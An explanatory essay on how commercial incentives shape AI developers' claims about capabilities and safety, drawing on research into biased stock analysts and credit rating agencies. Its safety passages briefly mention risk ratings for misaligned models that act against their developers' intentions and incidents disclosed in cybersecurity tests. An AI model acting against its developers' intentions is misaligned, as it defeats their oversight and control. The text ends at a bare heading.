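# Commercial incentives and the reliability of public claims about AI capabilities and safety

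## Who makes claims about AI systems, and how do they profit from them?

People with money at stake make many of the public claims about what AI systems can do, what they will do in future, and how dangerous they are. The companies that train AI models publish the test scores that customers use to choose among those models. They also write risk assessments that governments read, and they tell investors what to expect. Outsiders check some of these claims, but often only with the companies' permission.

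Finance has had a similar arrangement for decades. Investors rely on stock analysts whose employers also want business from the companies the analysts cover, and on credit ratings that borrowers pay for. Economists have been able to measure how these incentives affect the advice because it can later be checked against actual profits and unpaid debts.

The common feature is a conflict of interest, which arises when a person or firm that owes others an accurate judgement gains if the judgement leans one way. The term describes a position rather than conduct, so an analyst with a conflict may still give an honest opinion, and may be right.

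### Results, forecasts and safety claims

A measured result is a system's score on a test that someone has already run. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether an AI can write code good enough to merge into a real software project, compared with 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claims like this are the easiest to check because other people can in principle run the test again, but the settings matter. Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon (effort is roughly how much computing the model may use on a task), and Fable did worse at the maximum setting than one step below it. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) concludes that developers' specific scores were almost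 always correct but their headline claims often misled.

AI companies sometimes report individual achievements instead of benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. Physicists can check the solutions, but examples the seller chose don't show how often the model fails at similar problems.

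A forecast is a claim about what AI will do, ideally by a date. On its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic credits the previous version with "an early glimpse of how AI will soon contribute to scientific progress". That sentence gives no date and no measure of the contribution, so it is hard to see what would count against it. In October 2026, during talks to raise money, OpenAI gave investors a forecast that is easier to test. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expected its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) to reach at least $70 billion by the end of December. That is a prediction about a business rather than a technology, but anyone who sees the accounts in January can check whether it was right.

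A safety claim states that some risk is low or that some safeguard works. Developers make many of these claims in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to report its test results and safety measures. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, as "low rather than very low". It said it had raised the rating because of uncertainty created by incidents it had recently disclosed in its cybersecurity tests. The change counts against the simplest account of incentives, in which companies understate risks to look safe.

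A risk rating such as "low" rests on a long argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. Such claims combine test results with judgements about what the tests would have missed, and informed readers can disagree about the judgements. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) called the company's risk ratings ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thought most of the decisions came out well. He tentatively accepted "low" for misalignment but rejected Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for autonomy, because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research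 inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

### Where the money comes from

Developers profit from favourable claims most obviously through sales. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. Customers who have not tried it must rely mostly on published scores and other people's praise. Anthropic's filing to go public showed revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times the figure for a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $50 billion at the end of September.

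Investors supply still larger sums. Anthropic sold its first public shares in November at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. The share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion on the first day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI remains private and was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At Anthropic's peak price, a one per cent change was worth about $20 billion, more than the company had earned from customers in six months. A claim that slightly shifts investors' expectations can therefore be worth more than one that wins many customers.

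Shareholders have the same interest and sometimes put out their own figures. On 29 September the news site Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the *Financial Times* put it at about $50 billion and traced the higher number to OpenAI's investors, who had been trying to compare the company with Anthropic. Accounts of OpenAI's role conflict. Dina cites a Reuters report that the company had indicated the higher figure to investors, but also a CNN source who denied that it came from OpenAI.

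Claims also help a company hire and keep staff. Anthropic warned in its filing that many employees had joined for its safety mission, and that they might lose motivation or leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. Employees are therefore also an audience for its statements about safety. They are shareholders too, and could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading.

Regulation also gives developers a reason to care how their claims sound. A convincing case that risks are low weakens the argument for strict rules, and a developer that governments trust may win contracts and be consulted on new laws. Developers can also benefit from emphasising risks. Warning that a model is dangerous also promotes it as powerful, and a company that lists a danger in its share prospectus is harder to sue if the harm occurs. Anthropic's prospectus mentions both a coming "age of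 miracles" and "existential risks to society".

Vendors, which sell products or services that they say use AI, gain from claims about models that other firms trained. The largest vendors are hard to separate from the developers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. Amazon also owns nearly 15% of Anthropic, and Google owns about 14% (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). When Amazon sells access to Claude, it profits both as a reseller and as a part-owner of Anthropic, while also offering competing models of its own.

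Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety work. Some charge the developer a fee. Others rely on donations but still depend on the developer, because the most informative tests require access that the public does not have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers usually grant this access through private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and other ways of paying for the work. Several of them work for evaluators and would benefit if demand for audits grew.

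The last group is the owners of tests and leaderboards. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, such as the Intelligence Index of the company Artificial Analysis. Its owner needs readers and needs developers to take the ranking seriously, and some owners sell data or private testing to the companies they rank. Cognition, which owns the FrontierCode test, sells AI coding tools. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but "third-party benchmark", a phrase common in launch coverage, means only that the developer did not write the test. Anthropic still chose which fifteen lines of results to put in its launch table for Fable 5.2, and one of its two new models led on thirteen of them.

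### The roles in finance

An issuer is a company or government that raises money by selling shares, which are parts of a company, or bonds, which are loans the issuer promises to repay. Buyers want to know what they are getting, but the issuer has a strong incentive to describe it favorably.

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and publishes research on companies for investors. The analyst studies a company's accounts, questions its managers and writes a report, which usually contains an earnings forecast and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell the share. Readers can later compare the forecast with the reported profit. The bank pays the analyst's salary, and large investors pay the bank for the research, either directly or through commissions on their trades. The bank also arranges share sales for companies that its analysts write about, which creates a conflict of interest.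 An analyst whose employer does such work for the company being covered is called an affiliated analyst.

Since November, AI developers have literally had analysts of this kind. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and twenty other banks handled Anthropic's share sale, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so any of their analysts who cover the company are affiliated. US rules make those analysts wait at least ten days after a company's first share sale before publishing, so firms outside the deal published first. The broker Needham rated the share a "buy" and set a target price of $150. Bloomberg counted five "buy" ratings with an average target of about $116, roughly a fifth above the first day's close, while one analyst began coverage with no rating. These favourable ratings from firms with no part in the sale might reflect a good company, or a habit of optimism that does not depend on affiliation.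 The share price over the next year will help show which explanation is right.

A credit rating agency, such as Moody's or S&P, grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for a borrower that has defaulted, or failed to pay. The largest agencies use an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the borrower pays for its own grade. A few smaller agencies use an investor-pays arrangement and charge the investors who read the grades.

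The roles in AI line up with these only roughly.

| Role in AI | Main sources of gain | Nearest role in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sales of its models, investment, political goodwill | Issuer |
| Vendor | Sales of products built on AI | Issuer; a broker where it resells another firm's model |
| Third-party evaluator | Fees or donations, and continued access to models | Credit rating agency, most closely an issuer-pays one |
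| Leaderboard owner | Readers, investment, sometimes business from the firms it ranks | Sell-side analyst |

AI developers have a different role from analysts, so findings about biased analysts don't apply to them directly. An analyst judges someone else's company and owes the reader some independence. When Anthropic describes Claude, or OpenAI describes GPT-6, a seller is describing its own product, and most readers know to discount that. But developers also test their own systems and report the results. A system card reads like an inspection report, and for some risks the public has no other detailed assessment to compare it with.

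### Bias and accuracy

Bias is the average error in one direction, and accuracy is how close claims come to the truth. The two are easy to confuse, but a remedy can reduce bias while making claims less accurate, or the reverse.

Suppose that four AI models can each complete 60% of the tasks in some office job. Their developer claims 70% for every one of them. An outside tester, working only from public information, estimates 40%, 80%, 50% and 70%. The numbers are invented, but they separate the two ideas:

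| | Estimates | Average error (bias) | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 70, 70, 70, 70 | +10 points | 10 points |
| Outside tester | 40, 80, 50, 70 | 0 points | 15 points |

The tester's errors cancel out across models, so its figures are unbiased, but on a typical model they are further from the truth than the developer's. A rule that replaced the developer's figures with the tester's would remove the bias but leave a customer who buys one model worse informed. A reader who knew that the developer overstates by ten points could also subtract them and be exactly right, but could not correct the tester's scattered errors this way. Real bias is seldom so regular, but the example shows why independence without good access may disappoint, and why asking whether a reform made claims less flattering is not enough.

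Both measurements need a true value to compare with. Finance can supply one because a default is a recorded event with an agreed meaning. If an agency gives the same grade to a thousand bonds, a yearly default risk of 1% will produce about ten defaults and a risk of 10% about a hundred, so the two are easy to tell apart. There is no agreed counterpart for a claim that catastrophic risk from an AI model is "low". If the true chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, the probability of a year without one would be 99%, and if it were 10%, the probability would still be 90%. A year without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which figure was right. Smaller incidents, like those that led Anthropic to drop the word "very", give some evidence, but developers and their critics have no settled rule for how many incidents, or how serious, would prove a rating wrong.

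## How does a financial interest distort what experts say?

A financial interest can make published claims too favourable in four ways. An expert may exaggerate deliberately, or may sincerely hold an overly favourable view. A seller may collect several honest assessments and publish only the best, or may say nothing when the results are bad. Only the first of these requires a dishonest expert, so rules against lying don't address much of the problem.

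### Deliberate distortion

An expert who deliberately distorts a claim believes one thing and publishes another. *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) describes several pressures on stock analysts besides their banks' wish for business. Company managers often call to complain about low ratings, and they used to freeze out analysts who issued them. Large investors who already own a stock press analysts to stay positive about it.

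The financial pressure on experts can sometimes be measured in dollars. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana studied loans whose interest rate rises when a rating agency downgrades the borrower. Walt Disney took out a $2.25 billion credit line on such terms in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further cut to A- would have raised the interest rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, or up to $225,000 a year. Because borrowers pay the agencies that rate them, an agency that makes a costly downgrade hurts its own client.

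In the loans studied, when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average case and a fairly expensive one), the chance of a downgrade each quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a drop of about 25% from the usual rate. Herpfer and Maturana compared the same borrower, and often the same loan, at different times, so the result is hard to explain by borrowers having picked a lenient agency at the start.

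### Sincere over-optimism

Experts can also be wrong in a direction that profits them without knowing it, because people tend to work on what they already believe in. An analyst covers companies that look promising, an investor funds a technology that seems likely to succeed, and a researcher who expects little from AI is less likely to join an AI company. They may all report exactly what they think, but they are not a random sample of the people qualified to judge.

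Malmendier and Shanthikumar compare the way analysts come to cover a company to the winner's curse. In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win and therefore to overpay. Suppose that ten analysts study a company, that their opinions are right on average, and that only the most enthusiastic one decides to cover it. The public then hears the most favorable of the ten opinions, which will usually be too favorable. The analyst could correct for this by asking why the other nine chose not to cover the company, but may not think to do so.

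A financial interest can also bias judgement later. When a bank agrees to finance a company, its analyst learns that colleagues think well of the business and may give their view too much weight. People also tend to look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in evidence that suits them.

From outside, a sincere optimist and a deliberate distorter can look the same. Malmendier and Shanthikumar distinguished them by comparing analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts for the same company. A sincere enthusiast should be optimistic in both. An analyst who wants to please managers has reason to pair a glowing recommendation with a slightly low forecast, because managers like to announce profits that beat expectations. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found this pairing among affiliated analysts but not among unaffiliated ones. The test can't establish that an analyst is sincere,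 since one who is optimistic in both may still be exaggerating real enthusiasm.

The difference matters for policy because the threat of a fine may restrain someone who knows a claim is false, but someone who sincerely believes it sees no reason to stop making it.

### Shopping

Shopping means getting several assessments, or choosing among assessors, and publishing the most favourable result. It works even if every assessor is honest, because it selects assessments whose random errors happen to be favourable.

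Suppose each assessment equals the truth plus an independent error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The higher of two assessments equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the expected inflation is half the expected gap. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, or about 1.41*s*. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is about 0.80 of its standard deviation, so the expected inflation is about half of 0.80 × 1.41*s*, or 0.56*s*.

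The same calculation requires an integral for larger numbers. The last column below applies the results to an AI model with a true score of 60% on a test whose errors have a standard deviation of four points.

| Assessments obtained | Expected inflation of the best one | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 62.3% |
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 63.4% |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 66.2% |

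The inflation is proportional to *s*, so shopping helps the seller most where measurement is worst. Assessors who share a method also share some of its errors, so the seller gains less by going from one to another. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.75 would halve every figure in the middle column.

Bond issuers have had good opportunities to shop for favorable ratings. In *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the research, Jeon and Lovo (2013) quote the law professor John Coffee's testimony to Congress that agencies charged one fee for a consultation that indicated the likely rating and a second fee for the rating itself. A client who disliked the likely rating could leave without buying the rating. An AI developer can do something similar if a leaderboard lets it test several versions of a model privately and publish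 one score.

Issuers have limited opportunity to shop for favorable ratings. Jeon and Lovo discuss a large group of complex securities, more than 80% of which carried ratings from two or three agencies. There were only three large agencies, so an issuer that published ratings from all three had hidden little. Jeon and Lovo conclude that shopping in that market was "present but not pervasive".

### Silence

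A seller can also mislead by publishing nothing. Suppose that half of all investments are good and that an honest assessor is right nine times in ten. The assessor rates an investment as bad, and the seller doesn't publish the rating. An investor who understands the business will infer from the missing rating that it was bad and put the chance that the investment is good at 10%, while a more trusting investor will still put it at 50%. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) treats missing ratings this way, though the numbers here are only illustrative.

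Sellers can benefit from withholding a result because outsiders often can't tell whether a test was run. If everyone knew that it had been, sellers with middling results would publish them to avoid looking like the worst, and readers would rightly suspect those who still refused. Even Cole and Cooley, who argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation otherwise leads to sound ratings, accept that some distortion will always remain because buyers need not reveal the ratings they pay for.

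### When does reputation deter exaggeration?

Rating agencies have long answered their critics by saying that their business depends on trust. The argument is reasonable, but it only works under certain conditions. Let *G* be what an assessor gains now by inflating a claim, *p* the chance of being caught, and *F* the future profit that the assessor would then lose. An assessor who cares only about money inflates when

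*G* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose an inflated claim brings a gain of 1, but being caught means losing a future profit of 20. With a 3% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.6, so inflating the claim is more profitable than being honest. The break-even point is 5%, and at 10% the expected loss rises to 2, which exceeds the gain. A valuable reputation is therefore not enough to deter inflated claims if detection is unlikely.

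The calculation also assumes that exposure would cost the assessor everything. *Believe Only What You See* (Elamin, 2012) points out that after the 2008 financial crisis Moody's lost much of its revenue from rating structured products, securities built from pools of loans. Its revenue from other ratings dipped only slightly and then grew. If exposure costs an assessor 5 instead of 20, even a 10% chance of detection would not deter it.

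Concern for reputation does much less to prevent the other three kinds of distortion. Sincere optimists don't expect to be proved wrong, and when a client shops around for a favorable assessment, the assessor it chooses may be giving an honest opinion.

### What theorists have proved about rating agencies

Bolton and colleagues derive a version of the reputation condition from a model of the ratings market in which good investments never default and bad ones sometimes do. The rating agency gets an imperfect private signal about whether an investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating. It earns its fee only if the issuer buys and publishes the rating. Some investors are sophisticated and allow for these incentives. Others take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and have little personal stake in the result.

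Bolton and colleagues prove that the agency gives everyone a good rating when its fee is more than it expects to lose from damage to its reputation, and tells the truth when the fee is less. Only a default can expose a lie, so lying is safer in a boom, when fewer investments default. Suppose the agency's signal is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 10% of the time. An agency that ignores a bad signal then has a 9% chance of being caught, which is enough to deter it in the example above. If the default rate falls to 3%, the chance of being caught falls to 2.7% and inflating the rating becomes profitable. Booms may also bring in more trusting investors, who make an inflated rating more valuable.

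In the model, if both agencies are honest and enough investors are trusting, two agencies produce a worse outcome than one, because the issuer has two chances to get a good rating and can hide a bad one. Two honest agencies still do better than a single agency that inflates ratings. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010) are more pessimistic about competition. In *Credit Rating and Competition*, they find that competing agencies are more prone to inflate ratings than a monopolist.

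The results of Bolton and colleagues depend heavily on two assumptions. In their main model, the size of the reputational loss is fixed in advance, and investors can see after any default whether the agency lied. The second assumption is, as they say, "somewhat extreme", because real investors who see a default may have no way to tell a dishonest rating from bad luck.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a single rating agency whose reputation changes over time. Its reputation is the probability investors assign to its being committed to the truth rather than an opportunist. Reputation disciplines an opportunist only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When rating complex products becomes a major source of income, an opportunist is always too lax with some probability, and it inflates ratings for certain once its reputation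 is good enough. A good record can therefore indicate a higher risk of inflated ratings, because the agency has more trust to exploit.

The basic version of that model assumes that bad projects always default and good ones always repay, so outcomes soon expose a lie. It also assumes that an agency that loses its reputation over complex products loses its other business too. Elamin objects to both assumptions and argues that the first is what keeps the agency in the model honest. The Moody's figures count against the second.

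Elamin's own model drops the assumption that defaults reveal lies, since good projects sometimes default too. If investors can never verify a rating, there is no equilibrium in which the agency always tells the truth, however much it values future profit. Investors can't tell a lie from bad luck, so if they abandon the agency after every default, they will eventually abandon an honest one, and if they never abandon it, it can lie without penalty. If there is some fixed chance that the truth about a project comes out, honesty becomes possible for an agency that is patient enough. The less patient the agency is, the higher that chance must be, and a very impatient agency will lie even if verification is certain.

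In Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's (2009) model, as Jeon and Lovo explain, rating agencies always report what they find, but issuers choose which ratings to publish and some investors take those ratings at face value. Skreta and Veldkamp prove that published ratings are too high even though the agencies are honest. Honest ratings vary more when products are more complex, so the highest of several ratings tends to be further above the average. Ratings could therefore become inflated simply because products grew more complicated, even if the agencies' standards didn't fall.

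Theorists disagree about how much it matters who pays for a credit rating. Cole and Cooley place more blame on regulators. If the rules require a pension fund to hold highly rated bonds, issuers will pay for high ratings whether or not anyone believes them, and a damaged reputation harms the rating agency less.

### How much can readers correct?

Subtracting a known bias, as in the earlier example of four AI models, works only if the bias is the same for everyone. In practice, some sellers exaggerate more than others. Suppose the four models, which each complete 60% of the tasks, come from different developers, who overstate this figure by 0, 5, 15 and 20 points. A reader who knows only that the average overstatement is 10 points will subtract 10 from each claim and get 50%, 55%, 65% and 70%. The average is now right, but the four equal models appear to differ, and the honest developer's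 model ranks last. Discounting every claim equally therefore gives honest sellers a reason to start exaggerating too.

Shopping for a favorable assessment causes a similar problem, mainly because readers don't know how many assessments the seller obtained and so can't correct the score. A reader who knew that a score was the best of ten could subtract 1.54*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the error in a single honest assessment. The remaining error would have a standard deviation of about 0.59*s*, smaller than that of a single honest assessment.

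Sophisticated readers may protect themselves from an expert's bias without protecting anyone else. Herpfer and Maturana found that banks charged more for loans when the rating agency had a stronger reason to avoid a downgrade. A one-standard-deviation rise in the cost of a downgrade was associated with a 6% larger interest margin. A year later, when mutual funds and other less informed investors could buy the loans, much of the extra yield had disappeared. The banks were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them sooner.

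### Where distortion should be greatest

If these arguments are right, distortion should be greatest where claims are hard to check, outcomes arrive late and readers are not experts. Later evidence can test this prediction.

When claims are hard to check, experts who exaggerate are less likely to be caught. Honest assessments also vary more, which makes it easier to shop for a favorable one, and sincere optimists get fewer corrections. Exaggeration brings a larger gain when readers are inexpert, because they don't allow for it. Delayed exposure makes the penalty smaller in today's terms. If exposure comes ten years from now and the assessor discounts future money at 10% a year, a loss of 20 is equivalent to a loss of only 7.7 today. A 10% chance of detection then gives an expected loss of 0.77, which no longer outweighs a gain of 1.

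If the prediction holds for AI, developers should distort reproducible test scores least. They have more room to distort forecasts without dates and claims that a catastrophic risk is "low", which may go untested for years. The same claim should be less likely to mislead a company that can try the model on its own work than a small shareholder.

The prediction is about the size of the distortion, while the direction depends on which claims are profitable. Affiliated analysts biased their earnings forecasts downward, and an AI company may gain from dramatic warnings as well as from reassurance. The prediction is also consistent with some distortion in simple markets. The loans that Herpfer and Maturana studied were much less complex than the securities behind the 2008 crisis, yet rating agencies' reluctance to make costly downgrades stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016. One possible reason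 is that a downgrade a few months late is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution.

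## How biased were stock analysts, and did separating them from bankers help?

Stock analysts' work can be used to test whether the claims hardest to check are the most distorted. An earnings forecast can be checked within months, but a "buy" recommendation has no deadline, so the analyst can always argue that the share price will rise later. Recommendations favoured the banks' clients more than short-term forecasts did.

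### Underwriters' analysts and everyone else

In the 1990s a well-known analyst helped a bank win business. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), cite surveys in which about 75% of executives taking their companies public named the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation as key factors in choosing a bank. Analysts who helped bring in share sales could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a Morgan Stanley memo that set out a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients", which also applied to the research department.

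To see whether this affected the advice, Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that first sold shares in 1990 or 1991 and collected the 214 "buy" recommendations that analysts issued on them within a year of the sale. Analysts at the lead underwriter, the bank that managed the sale, issued 112 of these, and analysts at other firms issued 102. Michaely and Womack then compared each share's return with the average for companies of similar size.

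| Average return relative to companies of similar size | "Buy" from the underwriter's analyst | "Buy" from another firm's analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Investors who followed outside analysts' recommendations did 18 percentage points better over the year than those who followed the underwriters'. Adjusting for company size, industry and timing narrowed the gap only to 15.5 points. Underwriters also tended to recommend their clients' shares after the price had fallen, when the client most needed help, while outside analysts recommended shares that had been rising. Share prices reacted slightly less to the underwriters' recommendations, but that difference could be due to chance, and it was far too small to reflect how much worse those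 shares went on to perform.

Underwriters' picks did worse than other banks' picks, even though underwriters inspect a company closely before selling its shares and their analysts may have known things that outsiders didn't. A few incompetent banks can't explain the result. Michaely and Womack found that at 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, clients' shares did worse than those of the other new companies that the same bank recommended. If being a client made no difference, clients' shares would do worse at 12 or more of the 14 banks about 0.6% of the time.

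The analysts may still have been honestly mistaken. A company tends to hire the bank that thinks most highly of it, so the winner's curse applies here too, and an analyst who has spent months helping to sell a company may find it hard to judge it afresh. The sample is also fairly small and covers only newly listed companies, whose share prices swing widely.

Across the wider market, the difference in ratings was modest. Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied recommendations from 1994 to 2002, scoring a "strong buy" as 5 and a "strong sell" as 1. Among companies that had recently issued shares, affiliated analysts gave an average of 4.02 and unaffiliated analysts 3.87. The gap was small partly because almost all analysts were positive, with fewer than 5% of all recommendations being to sell. This comparison therefore measures the extra favour shown to a client and misses any optimism that the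 whole profession shared. The favour was clearer in the timing. Affiliated analysts took 68 days longer than unaffiliated ones to downgrade a share, but only 8 days longer to upgrade one.

### Which investors allowed for the bias?

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, looked at who bought and sold on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts published. They used trade size as a stand-in for investor type, since few individuals at the time made large trades. In their later work, they counted trades below $20,000 as small and those above $50,000 as large, and ignored those in between.

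Large traders showed no unusual reaction to a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders bought after a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold". In effect, large traders read each rating as less favourable than its label, while small traders took the label literally. Large traders also discounted positive advice more heavily when it came from an affiliated analyst. Small traders made no such distinction, although a company's underwriters are publicly known. As a result, the portfolios implied by small traders' trades earned less than they should have for their risk.

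Agrawal and Chen (2012), in *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, summarise a more reassuring earlier paper of theirs, in which they found that share prices and trading volumes responded less to the advice of more conflicted analysts, even during the boom of the late 1990s. Returns in the year after a recommendation changed also did not depend on the size of the conflict. They concluded that analysts' advice did not systematically mislead the investors who set prices. That fits the behaviour of the large traders, but it is hard to reconcile with the 18-point gap that Michaely and Womack found. The results may differ because Michaely and Womack studied newly listed companies, which have little public history, so outside investors have less information to check the underwriter's opinion against.

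### Why high ratings and low forecasts suggest intent

The strongest evidence that some of the distortion was deliberate is that affiliated analysts often paired glowing recommendations with low earnings forecasts. To gauge the size of this pattern, Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured an analyst's optimism as the difference between that analyst's figure and the current average of all analysts.

Forecasts in the last 80 days before the annual results were on average slightly below the consensus. When a recommendation was one standard deviation more favorable, this shortfall was about 5% smaller for unaffiliated analysts and about 58% larger for affiliated ones. Differences in temperament or skill don't explain this, because the pattern persisted among analysts who covered both clients and non-clients of their bank at the same time. When these analysts gave a more favorable recommendation,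 the shortfall was about 15% smaller for non-clients and about 59% larger for clients.

Affiliated analysts' low forecasts agreed better with their next recommendation than with the one in force at the time. They had apparently put the bad news into the forecast but left the old rating in place for a while. This is hard to explain as an honest belief that the company was a good long-term investment having a poor year.

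Inflating ratings but not forecasts also made commercial sense, because the two had different audiences. Small traders followed ratings, but bought after a new forecast whether it had gone up or down. Large traders responded to the direction of the forecast. An inflated rating therefore brought in small buyers and pleased the company's managers, and it did little harm with large clients, who discounted it anyway. An inflated forecast would have gained nothing from small traders and would have set managers a target they might miss.

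The statistical evidence is modest. The negative relationship among affiliated analysts would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the difference between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. Malmendier and Shanthikumar estimate that between 44% and 76% of even unaffiliated analysts' recommendations show strategic distortion, depending on the measure. Those figures are probably too high, because they count every recommendation that is even slightly more optimistic than the matching forecast, and random error alone would produce many of these.

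Their more useful finding is that distortion persists within individuals, so the person matters as well as the employer and the incentives. On the more refined of their two measures, an analyst who had distorted one recommendation had a 72% probability of distorting the next, against 30% for an analyst who had not. On the cruder measure, the figures were 79% and 69%.

### The conflict that did not show up in quarterly forecasts

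Agrawal and Chen used the revenue accounts of 163 securities firms that employed analysts, most of them private firms, to calculate what percentage of each firm's income came from investment banking and what percentage came from brokerage, the business of trading shares for customers. They compared these percentages with the quality of more than 170,000 quarterly earnings forecasts that about 3,000 analysts made between 1994 and early 2003.

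Agrawal and Chen found no relationship between how heavily a firm depended on investment banking and how biased or accurate its analysts' quarterly forecasts were, after controlling for the age of the forecast, the firm's resources, and the analyst's experience and workload. This was true even for technology shares and during the boom years, when analysts should have been most tempted to bias their forecasts.

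Forecasts of long-term growth, which cover three to five years, were however more optimistic at firms that relied more on brokerage. Optimism brings in more commissions because a positive forecast can persuade anyone to buy, while a negative one mostly persuades people who already own the share to sell. Analysts at these firms also revised their quarterly forecasts more often, and further tests suggested that they did so more to generate trades than to inform investors. Agrawal and Chen think that concern for reputation kept analysts honest when the next quarter's results could prove them wrong, but much less so when the results were years away.

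The result is compatible with the evidence from recommendations, because Agrawal and Chen measured how much a whole firm depends on investment banking, while Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked at particular clients. A bank that earns half its income from deals has no reason to flatter every company its analysts cover. Pressure from managers can also push forecasts up to make a company look promising, or down to make the target easy to beat, and these effects may cancel out in an average. They would still make forecasts less accurate, but Agrawal and Chen found no sign of that.

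The distortion also may not have won banks much business. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, cited by Agrawal and Chen, found that optimistic recommendations generally did not help a bank become the lead underwriter of a share or bond sale, though they did help it win a secondary role in deals that a commercial bank led. Banks may have overestimated how much business optimism would win them, or feared what would happen if they alone stopped.

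### What the Global Settlement required

In 2001 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating the bank Merrill Lynch and its internet analyst Henry Blodget. Other cases followed, and regulators pointed to Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney, perhaps the most influential telecoms analyst of the boom. In November 1999 Grubman had raised his rating of AT&T from "hold" to "strong buy", apparently to help his bank win banking business from AT&T.

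Ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion under the Global Settlement with Spitzer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the federal markets regulator) and other authorities. The parties announced the terms in December 2002 and completed the agreement in April 2003. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners joined in 2004. The banks had to give research and investment banking separate managers and stop sending analysts to sales presentations with bankers. They had to base analysts' pay on the quality and accuracy of their research, not on the deals it brought in. Each report had to disclose whether the bank did business with the company it covered. Analysts and bankers often needed a chaperone from the legal or compliance department when they talked to each other.

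The agreement also set aside $430 million of the total to give investors research from independent firms. The premise was that analysts without conflicts do better work, but the evidence that Agrawal and Chen review is mixed. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman found that shares did worse after upgrades from brokers with investment banking business than after upgrades from other brokers and independent research firms. But Jacob, Rock and Weber found that investment banks' analysts made more accurate and less optimistic short-term forecasts than analysts at independent firms. Banks can pay for better analysts and more support, so an independent firm without these may make more errors even if it is honest.

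The settlement's effect is hard to isolate because several general rules took effect at about the same time. Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Reg FD, took effect in October 2000 and required companies to give important information to everyone at once. Until then, managers could brief favoured analysts privately, which gave analysts a reason to stay in favour. Most provisions of new rules from the industry's self-regulatory bodies followed in July 2002. These rules separated analysts' pay from investment banking at all firms, including those outside the settlement.

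### Favouritism fell at the banks that had paid

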